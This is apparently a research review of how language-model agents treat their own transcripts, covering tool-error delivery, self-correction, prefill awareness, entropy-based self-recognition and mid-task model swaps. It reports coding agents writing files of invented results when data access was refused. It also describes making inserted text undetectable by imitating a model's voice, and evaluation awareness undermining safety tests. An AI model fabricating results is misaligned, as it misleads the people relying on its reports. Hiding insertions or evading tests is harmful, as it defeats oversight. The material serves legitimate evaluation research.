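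A second experiment measured adoption, or how often the agent's final answer accepted the false claim. On maths tasks it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a claim inserted into its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but adopted the same claim from an external source at most 3.3% of the time. This is stronger evidence that source matters, because it concerns the final answer. Adoption also depended on the instructions, rising from 3.3% to 70% when one sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

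### Five ways to deliver a tool error

A failed tool call is also part of the agent's own history, and the harness can present it in several ways. In the experiments described earlier, Woo and colleagues varied where the error appears, whether a sentence of guidance accompanies it, whether the failed exchange stays in the record, and whether the added text starts a new user turn. They compared five conditions, C0 to C4, across 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

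| Condition | Failed call and its result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance, usually added to the user's earlier request |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

The note describes the failed call and quotes its error, and the guidance gives the next step. If a flight search times out, the guidance is that the failure is temporary and repeating the call should work. For other errors, the guidance is to change the arguments if the agent can fix the problem and to tell the user if it can't, such as when access is refused. The experiments therefore measure how well agents respond to advice in different places, and much less how well they diagnose errors themselves.

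An initial study of six models tested the note without guidance. When a temporary error stayed in the tool result, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers moved the error into a note and removed the failed exchange, these five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. However, two models became much less likely to stop after an error they could not fix. The note seems to have made models more willing to call the tool again, even when they should have stopped.

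The problem was most severe in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unfixable errors in C0, 2% in C2 and 100% in C3. With a form like C2, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the text said "Do not call any tool again." Adding a new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60.

C2 removes the exchange and also puts the note in an earlier message than C3 does. C4 gives the note its own turn, which helps separate the two effects. On synthetic tasks, C2 scored 3.9 points below C3 among the smaller models and 5.3 below among the larger ones, while C4 scored 3.8 and 1.9 points below C3. The separate turn therefore recovered almost none of the loss in the smaller group but about two-thirds of it in the larger group, which suggests that both the missing exchange and the note's position matter. When Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were excluded,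 C2 and C3 scored almost the same.

On failures from real coding sessions, C3 raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 points over C0, to 55.6% for one Qwen model and 57.8% for another. This gain combines the effects of the guidance, the note and the new turn.

### Whether better delivery completes more tasks

Woo and colleagues then built C3 into the software that runs the model, which had to detect and classify errors for itself. They tested it on ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark from *When Tools Fail*. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults. Qwen3-8B passed 43% of runs with a temporary explicit fault, up from 3%.

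The software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and no guidance for most of the rest. A client program with access to the type of every injected fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the tool result, where guidance was less effective in the earlier studies. Identifying the error correctly may therefore matter more than how the guidance is presented.

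The same software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's Loud/Quiet tasks, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. There was probably little to gain, because timeouts and renamed parameters had barely lowered recovery in Kraishan's experiment, and the software gives no guidance for missing tools.

In a small test with a coding agent, the data service refused access, so the agent could not do the task honestly. With C3, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without C3, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%. Because C3 copies text from a tool into a user turn, it could give malicious instructions in an error message more authority.

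### Ability, training and the harness

Models correct many simple inserted errors when someone else supplies them, so a lack of ability can't explain most of their failures to correct the same errors in their own turn. Training explains more of these failures, and Tsui argues that the examples used to train assistants rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. After Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning samples containing such corrections, almost none of them about maths, the share of school maths errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Across the three tests, the blind spot fell by 76%. A small part of that reduction is misleading, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors in two of the tests.

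Tsui also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes the user's text from the model's own, and shifted the activity towards the user's side while the model processed its own error. On school maths, this raised the correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The model corrected 65.2% of errors from the user, so the shift closed over a third of the gap. Speaker labels therefore have a causal effect, but they seem to be only part of the explanation, because "Wait" barely changed this activity and still increased correction. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on how errors spread through a model's attention.

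Models may also repeat an error simply because its wording is in front of them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed call and its error message raised the probability of choosing that call again from 0.06 to 0.54, among four candidate actions. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and split the change in two:

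log p(error) − log p(before) = [log p(neutral) − log p(before)] + [log p(error) − log p(neutral)]

Here p is the probability of writing the failed call again. The first bracket, which measures the effect of having the call in the record at all, accounted for 83% of the increase. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase. Deleting the failed attempt produced the most repetition, because the model was back in the situation where it had made the mistake.

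In Gumaan's neutral condition, the failed call still appeared under the model's name, so the 83% could include an effect of the speaker label as well as copying. Showing the same call in a user message would separate the two effects. The result may also not apply to larger models, since most of those in the first study by Woo and colleagues repeated calls too rarely after temporary errors.

The harness can change whether a model uses what it knows, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a separate session, so that the work arrives as outside text. The paper does not measure the blind spot directly. This kind of review should help most with errors the model can already recognise. Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that these are a minority, at least in small models.

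## Whether a model can tell its own earlier words from inserted ones

A test that edits an agent's past works as intended only if the agent treats the edited text as its own. If the airline agent corrects a quote that a tester has altered, it may have rechecked the fares, which is what the tester wants to measure. But it may also have detected that the sentence doesn't read like its own writing and treated the whole message as suspect. In that case, it might miss the same mistake in a message it wrote itself, and the test would overstate how well it catches its own errors.

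### Detection and resistance

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish text it produced from text that someone inserted or edited under its name. The researchers measured it with trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. Harmful topics would have made the results harder to interpret, since a model that refuses to continue a plan for world domination may object to the plan without suspecting that anyone inserted it. The researchers asked each model 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only those on which the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences.

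For the main comparison, the tested model itself wrote in favour of the option it liked less, and the researchers placed this text in a fresh conversation. They inserted it as part of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. The inserted reasoning and answer openings broke off mid-sentence, so the model had to continue from them. After the complete turn, the user asked for one final answer.

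The researchers scored resistance and detection separately. A model resisted if its final answer moved away from the inserted position. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer without reasoning first. It detected the insertion if it answered "not me". The table gives the results for Opus 4.5.

| Where the text went | Flagged as inserted | Flagged but followed anyway | Resisted without flagging |
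|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an untouched answer. Wang and colleagues combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions a model flags and the share of untouched answers it accepts. A model that accepts every untouched answer scores 67.5% even if it flags only 35% of insertions.

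Detection rates varied widely across the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the insertions in its reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings, with a few false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08) across all models, places and directions of argument. That figure compares average rates, and the two can be more closely linked in one model's individual answers. For insertions in the reasoning of Opus 4.5, the published shares imply that the model resisted about two-thirds of those it flagged and under 40% of those it didn't. This doesn't show that suspicion caused the resistance, because the detection question came after the answer and the model's own change of mind may have made it suspicious. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged an earlier turn, half of the explanations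 cited a contradiction, usually between that turn and the final answer.

One experiment changed the level of suspicion by warning Opus 4.5 in a system prompt that some of its text might be inserted. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the prompt also told the model to refuse to be steered by content that wasn't its own, so part of the rise in resistance may be the model following that instruction. With the warning, the model also abandoned its own unaltered earlier answer in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

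The wording of the detection question matters nearly as much. In one comparison, letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. For earlier turns, either reasoning or a detailed description of prefill attacks raised balanced accuracy from near chance to about 70%. Leaving out any mention of an attack lowered accuracy in every case. The 9–35% range is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a fixed measure of it.

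The results for earlier turns matter most to anyone testing the newest Claude models. Those models reject requests that supply the start of their reply, so an earlier turn is the only one of the three places where a tester can still insert text. The results for inserted reasoning are the least natural, because the researchers could not write into the hidden reasoning of commercial models and instead put a visible "thinking" tag in the answer. When Opus 4.5 flagged this text, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the tag. But the tag may not be why it detected the insertion, since the untouched answers that Wang and colleagues print for this condition contain the same tag, and Opus 4.5 flagged none of its untouched answers when it had to reply immediately.

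### Style and preference

Inserted text can stand out because of its style or its argument. To separate the two, the researchers had other models rephrase each insertion without changing its argument, and compared insertions that supported the model's usual choice with insertions that opposed it.

Style mainly affected detection. For Opus 4.5, foreign phrasing multiplied the odds of a flag by 4.7, which would turn a 10% chance into about 34%. The multiplier was 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but style had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Foreign phrasing had essentially no effect on resistance once the researchers controlled for the direction of the argument.

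A model's preference mainly affected whether it resisted the inserted text. Text that argued against the model's usual choice multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 in all eight models, but had a much smaller effect on detection in the Claude models. Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, but was no more likely to flag the text. Much of what looks like a reaction to tampering may therefore be the model returning to an answer it would have given anyway.

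The gap between resisting insertions and detecting them was widest on higher-stakes questions. On 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 48.7% for the trivial choices. But its balanced accuracy at detecting them was only 52.7%, close to chance, compared with 67.2% for the trivial choices. It usually blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own error. In one case, an inserted turn said that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and remarked that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

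This partly helps testers who study error correction, because the model was still treating the text as its own when it corrected it. But when the inserted text is an opinion, the correction rate may mostly measure how strongly the model leans toward the opposite opinion. An edited fare involves no such preference, so the style of the edit is more likely to be the problem there.

A tester can reduce that problem by imitating the model's voice. When the writer of the inserted text could see five of the model's ordinary answers, Opus 4.5 flagged only 6% of insertions in its reasoning and none in the other two places. Sonnet 4.5's flagging rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less, so a model can still drift back to its usual view when it doesn't notice the insertion.

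At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of these and Sonnet 4.5 nearly all, but Qwen3-coder flagged 0.1% and DeepSeek V3 none. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in all capitals and 96% of those in a cute internet dialect full of stutters. A model that misses subtle insertions may therefore still be able to notice a foreign style, although such extreme text may also lead a model to play along.

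### Remarks without prompting

Testers do not normally ask an agent whether someone has tampered with its history, so its unprompted behaviour matters more for most experiments. To examine this, the researchers took 198 existing conversations and either left one assistant turn alone or replaced it with text from another source. They tested 14 models on a total of 2,772 versions.

Some models did well when asked to rate how suspicious a turn was. The score is the chance that a model rates a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below 0.5. This is a weaker test of self-recognition than the first, because the original turns did not come from the tested model either. A model could do well by spotting a turn that didn't match the others.

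When asked only to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of conversations. In one case, the researchers inserted a passage about the software LangChain into a conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100 when asked, but when asked only to continue, it carried on with the original subject and didn't mention the passage.

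A transcript without complaints is therefore poor evidence that the model accepted everything in it. The low rate of complaints does suggest that open accusations of forgery will rarely disrupt an ordinary test, at least with these models. To learn more, a tester has to ask the model whether it suspects any text was inserted, and should ask in a separate copy of the run because the question raises suspicion.

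### Misleading cues in agent transcripts

Agents' transcripts are longer than these conversations and contain many more clues about their origin. Wang and colleagues had six models produce coding runs, simulated office work and ordinary chats. They then showed each model its own and other models' transcripts and asked who wrote the assistant's part. The table gives balanced accuracy for four wordings of the question.

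| Question | Opus 4.5, coding | Opus 4.6, coding | GPT-5.2, coding | GPT-5.2, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about insertion | 80.0% | 54.3% | 41.0% | 74.0% |
| Doesn't mention insertion | 53.7% | 52.7% | 42.2% | 53.5% |
| Asks for reasoning first | 52.2% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Explains prefill attacks in detail | 76.7% | 86.3% | 58.2% | 72.9% |

The models' accuracy at recognising their own work depended heavily on how the question was asked, which suggests that the ability is not stable. Asking for reasoning before the answer made Opus 4.6 much more accurate but brought Opus 4.5 close to chance. On chats, Opus 4.5 was near chance with every wording.

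Success was one misleading cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the task. Shown a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." It had no such memory and seems to have judged by the quality of the work. This could distort a recovery test, because an inserted error can make a run fail, and a model may disown the run just because it failed.

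The researchers' own software introduced another cue. When the evaluation framework Inspect reloaded certain transcripts by GPT-5.2, it added a hidden tag containing a message identifier to the end of each assistant turn. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as its reason for answering "not me". Keeping the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on coding runs, but the second shift could easily be chance because there were only 47 coding runs.

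A sham control, in which the tester saves and reloads a Claude model's own transcript, would not have caught this problem, because the tags came only from GPT-5.2's messages. Only the foreign transcripts would carry the tag, and the tester would mistake the difference for self-recognition. Comparing the exact text that reaches the model, as Woo and colleagues did in their experiments on error messages, would reveal the tag.

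### The missing control for misaligned transcripts

Some safety evaluations insert misbehaviour into an agent's past to see whether the agent continues it. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent misbehaves, for example by copying its own weights out of a company or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off in its last quarter, let the tested model take the next step, and then asked the model whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

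If a model stops misbehaving because it recognises that the misbehaviour wasn't its own, the evaluation doesn't show what it would do after misbehaving on its own. Developers could overestimate how safe it is. GPT-5.2 declined to continue in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The newer models may behave better, but may also be better at recognising inserted text or a test.

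The 88% figure can't settle this without a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of its own genuine misdeeds that the model disowns. Measuring that rate would have required transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really misbehaved, and these are hard to obtain. The model's balanced accuracy would be 94% if it accepted all its genuine misdeeds as its own, but 50% if it disowned 88% of those too. In the second case, the answer "not me" would show only that the model disowns bad behaviour. That case is plausible, because on coding runs Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of the author and disowned most of its own successful work.

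In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility seems closer to a failure to resist inserted text than a failure to detect it, and a model can detect the text without resisting it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a related problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Mythos 5.2's November 2026 system card and objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A clumsy insertion could make a model suspect a test, but a model can also suspect one when nobody has edited its transcript, so the 43% does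 not measure prefill awareness.

### What a model's uncertainty reveals

When researchers ask a model about its past, the question affects the answer. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can instead look there for signs that it recognizes its own words, for example in its uncertainty about the next word.

A model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy summarises how spread out these probabilities are:

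H = −Σ p log p

Suppose only two words could come next. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a 50% chance, 0.33 if the chances are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%. Low entropy means the model gives nearly all the probability to one word, whether or not that word is right.

The surprise of a word is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the 90–10 case, the likely word has a surprise of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.33, the same as the entropy. Entropy is therefore the average surprise when words are drawn from the model's own distribution.

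G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five open models answer the same 20 questions, on subjects such as coffee and the French Revolution. Each model then read all five models' answers, presented as its own turns. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This rules out the explanation that one model's prose is simply easy for every model to predict.

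The effect grew with model size. It was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion, in the same units as the example above. Llama-3.1-70B was also more certain when text was formatted as the assistant's turn, whoever had written it, and more certain still when the text was its own. When the researchers told all five models to write as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text.

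The effect also depended on training. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 is available at several stages, so G. and Lindsey could test each stage on its own writing:

| Stage of training | Lower entropy on its own text? |
|---|---|
| Prediction of ordinary text only | No |
| Plus imitation of example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Plus training on preferred and rejected answers | In every format |
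| Plus reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | In every format, with a larger gap |

The second and third stages train on fixed examples rather than on text the model generates during training. A model can therefore acquire the effect without training on its own output, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that this training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turns, so it finds fewer surprises there and becomes more confident still.

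### From surprise to uncertainty

The entropy gap may arise without the model tracking who wrote the text. A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text contains fewer low-probability words, by its own estimate, than another model's text does. If low-probability words make the model's next predictions less certain, its predictions will be more certain after its own text.

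G. and Lindsey tested the second step directly. They fixed a context, added one more token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. The relative change roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right measures how surprising the token was compared with what the model expected. In the 90–10 example it is about −0.7 for the likely word and +6.1 for the unlikely one. Since a is positive, the likely word tends to lower entropy and the unlikely one to raise it.

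The slope a was similar for a chat model and for the same model before chat training. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. However, all the chat measurements came from the start of a reply, so the negative β may apply only there and not to the whole of the assistant's turn.

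The researchers also found a pattern in the activity of Llama-3.1-70B that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activity towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it towards low surprise lowered it. A similar pattern that tracks entropy itself had almost no causal effect on the prediction's entropy. Pushing the model across that pattern's whole range, from 0 to 0.93, changed the entropy in chats by only 0.04.

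Inserted words can be surprising to a model even if it wrote them itself in another context. When a user asks Llama to think of a food, its choice is largely determined before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey made it begin its answer to this open question with "Haggis is", which it had written when asked to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open question than after the request to describe haggis, and they found the same pattern in all eight topics they tried. In the model without chat training, entropy was lower after the open question, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a choice it had not yet made.

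This complicates using a passage from another of the agent's own runs as a control. The style will match, but the passage may still conflict with what the agent was about to do.

### Changing what the model compares

Llama-3.1-70B can also tell whether someone supplied the start of its answer. G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance of this, had it answer a question, and then asked whether it had happened. To investigate how the model reached its verdict, they altered its cache, which holds a set of numbers for each token it has processed. The model uses these numbers when it processes later tokens, instead of processing the earlier text again. Replacing part of the cache therefore changes the information the model has about earlier tokens while the visible transcript stays the same.

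The experiment worked in two directions:

1. Llama freely answered a request to think of a food and correctly reported that nobody had supplied the opening. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's question with those from "Describe haggis". Llama could now report an insertion that had never happened.
2. Llama received the open question and an inserted opening about haggis, and correctly flagged it. The researchers made the same replacement. Llama now accepted the opening as its own.

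The first change produced false reports in all eight subjects, at one or more points of intervention. The researchers tested the second change on the five subjects where Llama reliably noticed the insertion. Llama's probability of reporting an insertion started between 0.56 and 0.99 in these subjects. The change lowered it to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

Both changes worked even when the researchers made them after Llama had finished its answer and was about to judge it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it judges the answer, rather than relying on an assessment formed while writing it.

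The comparison also seems to be separate from the surprise mechanism. The researchers split the effect of the replacement into the part along the patterns for surprise and entropy and the remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. This may help explain why detection and resistance did not go together in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, although those experiments tested different models and did not examine their internals.

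G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and an intention that the model stored while reading the question. But the numbers they replaced also encode the question. If the cache contains "Describe haggis" and the answer is about pizza, an outside reader would notice the mismatch without access to anyone's intentions. Llama may instead be checking whether the answer fits the question. A cleaner experiment would change the plan and keep the question the same.

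### Planting an intention

In concept injection, a tester finds the pattern of a model's internal activity that represents a concept, then adds that pattern while the model reads unrelated text. G. and Lindsey build on earlier experiments in which models could sometimes detect and name a concept injected this way.

Testers can also combine the technique with an inserted word. Suppose a tester puts "umbrella" into an answer about music and asks the model whether it meant to write that. The model has good reason to call the word a mistake. If the tester also plants the concept of an umbrella in the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model becomes more likely to accept the word as intended. The transcript is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best in these experiments, but results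 also varied with how developers had trained the models.

It is less clear what the model reads from that state. It may consult a record of what it was about to say, which would give it direct access to its own earlier activity. Or it may work out an answer from weaker evidence. A planted concept makes related words, such as "umbrella", less surprising to the model. The model may then infer that it chose the word, without direct access to what it had intended to say.

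An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by making the word equally expected without the injection, for instance by having the user mention umbrellas earlier. If the model then accepted the word as often as it does after the injection, familiarity would be enough to explain the result. If it accepted the word more often after the injection, the case for a stored intention would be stronger.

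### How much surprise can explain

These experiments support a self-model in the limited sense that some behaviour depends on whether text fits what the model would have written, which doesn't require the model to represent itself as an author. Lower entropy on its own answers could follow from ordinary surprise, and a good editor can notice an out-of-place phrase in someone else's writing. The cache experiment is the strongest evidence of something more, because the information that changed the verdict lay outside the patterns for surprise, but a mismatch between question and answer might still explain that result.

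A direct test would compare a model's entropy on its own passages with its entropy on passages by other models that are exactly as predictable to it. If the entropy gap disappeared, predictability would explain it; otherwise, the model would have to be using some other sign of authorship.

The internal evidence also comes from open models well behind the frontier, tested on short questions. G. and Lindsey point out that an agent's record alternates between its own words and large amounts of text from tools and files, and they do not know whether the effect changes in that setting. In the airline task, a database result arrives after nearly every action. If each result raises the model's uncertainty, the model may find an edited price in its own message much harder to notice than an inserted opinion about video games.

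## Experiments that swap the model: quality and cost

If the airline agent changes models after step 6, the new model has to collect payment for a fare difference it didn't calculate. Companies switch to a stronger model mid-task when a cheap one gets stuck, or to a cheaper model to save money once the hard part seems to be over.

### What crosses to the new model

The new model can receive the transcript in full, as a summary or not at all. Files and databases stay as the old model left them, mistakes included. The new model normally can't reuse the old model's cache. *KVShareArena* (2026) notes that models with different weights store different numbers for the same text, even if they share an architecture. A new model that receives the full transcript therefore has to process all of it again, which can mean tens of thousands of tokens, according to *CacheLink* (2026).

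Switching models adds cost because the new model must reread the earlier text without the discount that providers give for text a model has already cached. *Switchcraft* (2026), which tests a system that picks a model for every turn, reports that OpenAI's discount is 90%. Frequent switching can still save money. In those tests, keeping the current model for as long as the system expected it to answer correctly cost 7.3% more than choosing again each turn, with similar accuracy.

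Researchers have begun to translate caches between models. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, used a linear formula to do this for six pairs of related models. In four pairs, the receiving model kept 73–98% of the accuracy it had when it read the text itself, but in the other two accuracy fell sharply. In the experiments below, the new model reads text instead of a translated cache, so it gets information about the old model's plans only from the transcript and files.

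### A different model for the last turn

The simplest design changes the model for a single turn. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last. They tried every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The effect of A's turns on B is

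Δ(A→B) = B's average score after A's turns − B's average score after its own turns

On CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how closely the words of the last answer match the correct one. On Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions, such as a required keyword or length, and a conversation passes only if it satisfies all of them. The table gives some of the largest effects, in points, and the effect of each reverse swap.

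| Benchmark | GPT model | Other model | Effect on the other model when it goes last | Effect on the GPT model when it goes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF | GPT-5 nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.5 | +13.1 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.6 | +9.6 |
| Multi-IF | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| CoQA | GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| CoQA | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 3 Flash | −2.1 | +4.2 |

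Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, compared with about four expected by chance on each. Adding two numbers, one for how much the earlier model's turns help or harm other models and one for how the model that takes over responds to other models' turns, explains 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The first number is moderately consistent across the benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but the second is not (about 0.2), so a model that copes well with other models' turns in one task may cope badly in another.

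The Multi-IF gains partly reflect the first model's work, because the score depends on how well that model handled the early instructions. CoQA is a cleaner test because only the last answer counts and the second model can still check the passage. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models rely on earlier answers, for instance to decide whom "she" refers to, instead of going back to the passage.

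### Handing over unfinished code

In *The Handoff Tax* (August 2026), Ganz and colleagues swapped models during much longer tasks, the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model in each pair is stronger and more expensive. An escalation is a switch to the stronger model, and a downshift is a switch to the weaker one.

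The seven switch points run from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the starting model's usual run length. Ganz and colleagues calculated them separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, so that the later switches wouldn't happen mostly on hard tasks. For Haiku, the 25th percentile is step 37 on easy tasks and step 63 on hard ones.

The new model always inherits the edited files. It also receives the full transcript, a summary written by the old model, a summary it writes itself after reading the transcript, or no transcript. In the last case, it gets the original task and a note that a previous agent worked on it. These four interfaces, seven switch points and two directions make 56 conditions, and the two models working alone add two more. Testing all 58 conditions on 500 tasks with both model pairs took 58,000 runs.

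Ganz and colleagues measure how much of the stronger model's advantage survives the swap:

quality recovery = (success with the swap − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

When Haiku handed its full transcript to Opus, the agent solved 69.2% of tasks. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%, so

(69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7) = 8.5 / 18.5 ≈ 46%

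The published figure is 47%, because they calculate recovery at each switch point and then average the seven results.

| What the new model receives | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the old model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the new model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No transcript | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

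Stronger models that took over from weaker ones did best without the earlier transcript. Dropping it raised success rates by 3.1 points for Opus and 12.2 points for Sol. Weaker models that took over from stronger ones did worst without it, and their success rates fell by 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 points for Luna. All four 95% intervals exclude zero. The rise from 47% to 64% for Opus makes its gain look larger than it is, because those percentages are shares of the 18.5-point gap between Haiku and Opus.

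The weaker model's edits also seem to lower the stronger model's success rate. Opus solved 79.2% of tasks from a fresh start, 72.4% with Haiku's edits, and 69.2% with both the edits and the transcript. For Sol, the corresponding figures were 83.7%, 79.7% and 67.5%. Most of the drop therefore came with the edits in the Claude pair and with the transcript in the GPT pair.

### What an escalation costs

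The next table compares escalation with using the stronger model from the start and with abandoning the weaker model's work partway and restarting with the stronger model. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from existing runs by adding the cost of the weaker model's abandoned steps to the cost of a complete run by the stronger model.

| Approach | Claude: solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: cost per task |
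|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Restart with the stronger model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Escalate, full transcript | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Escalate, old model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Escalate, no transcript | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |

When Claude Opus takes over from Claude Haiku, continuing from the full transcript costs more and solves fewer tasks than restarting. Haiku takes about 80 steps on a task that Opus finishes in 31, so Opus has a long transcript to reread at every step. Each step costs 2.2 times as much as when Opus starts from a summary written by Haiku. Luna takes only about 14 steps and leaves a shorter transcript, so continuing from it costs less than restarting, but is much less successful.

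Dropping the transcript may not be cheaper than restarting with Opus, since a second comparison in the paper, on nearly the same tasks, puts its cost at $0.94. Claude escalations, otherwise poor value, may be worthwhile on hard tasks. With a summary or no transcript, they cost less on these tasks than using Opus alone and recovered 65–74% of its advantage, but only about 24 hard tasks reached each switch point.

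Downshifts were better value. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks when it continued from Opus's full transcript, compared with 54.6% alone, while the cost rose only from $0.41 to $0.51. Haiku's solo score is lower here because a different set of tasks reached the switch. Luna solved 81.0% after taking over from Sol, close to Sol's 85.8%, but Sol's part of the run accounted for most of the cost. Without the transcript, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with the old model's summary, and Luna took 2.0 times as many, presumably because they had to rediscover what the old model had learned.

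Escalating later worked less well. With the full transcript, Opus recovered 57% of its advantage at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four later ones, while Sol's recovery fell from 44% to 30%.

### Tasks that reveal information later

SWE-bench tasks state the whole problem at the start, but Ganz and colleagues also tested 535 conversations in which the user reveals the requirements one at a time. In these conversations, the Claude escalations recovered 86% of Opus's advantage and the downshifts only 31%, though the coding results might suggest the opposite. Only the model that finishes receives the complete request, so it helps if that model is the stronger one.

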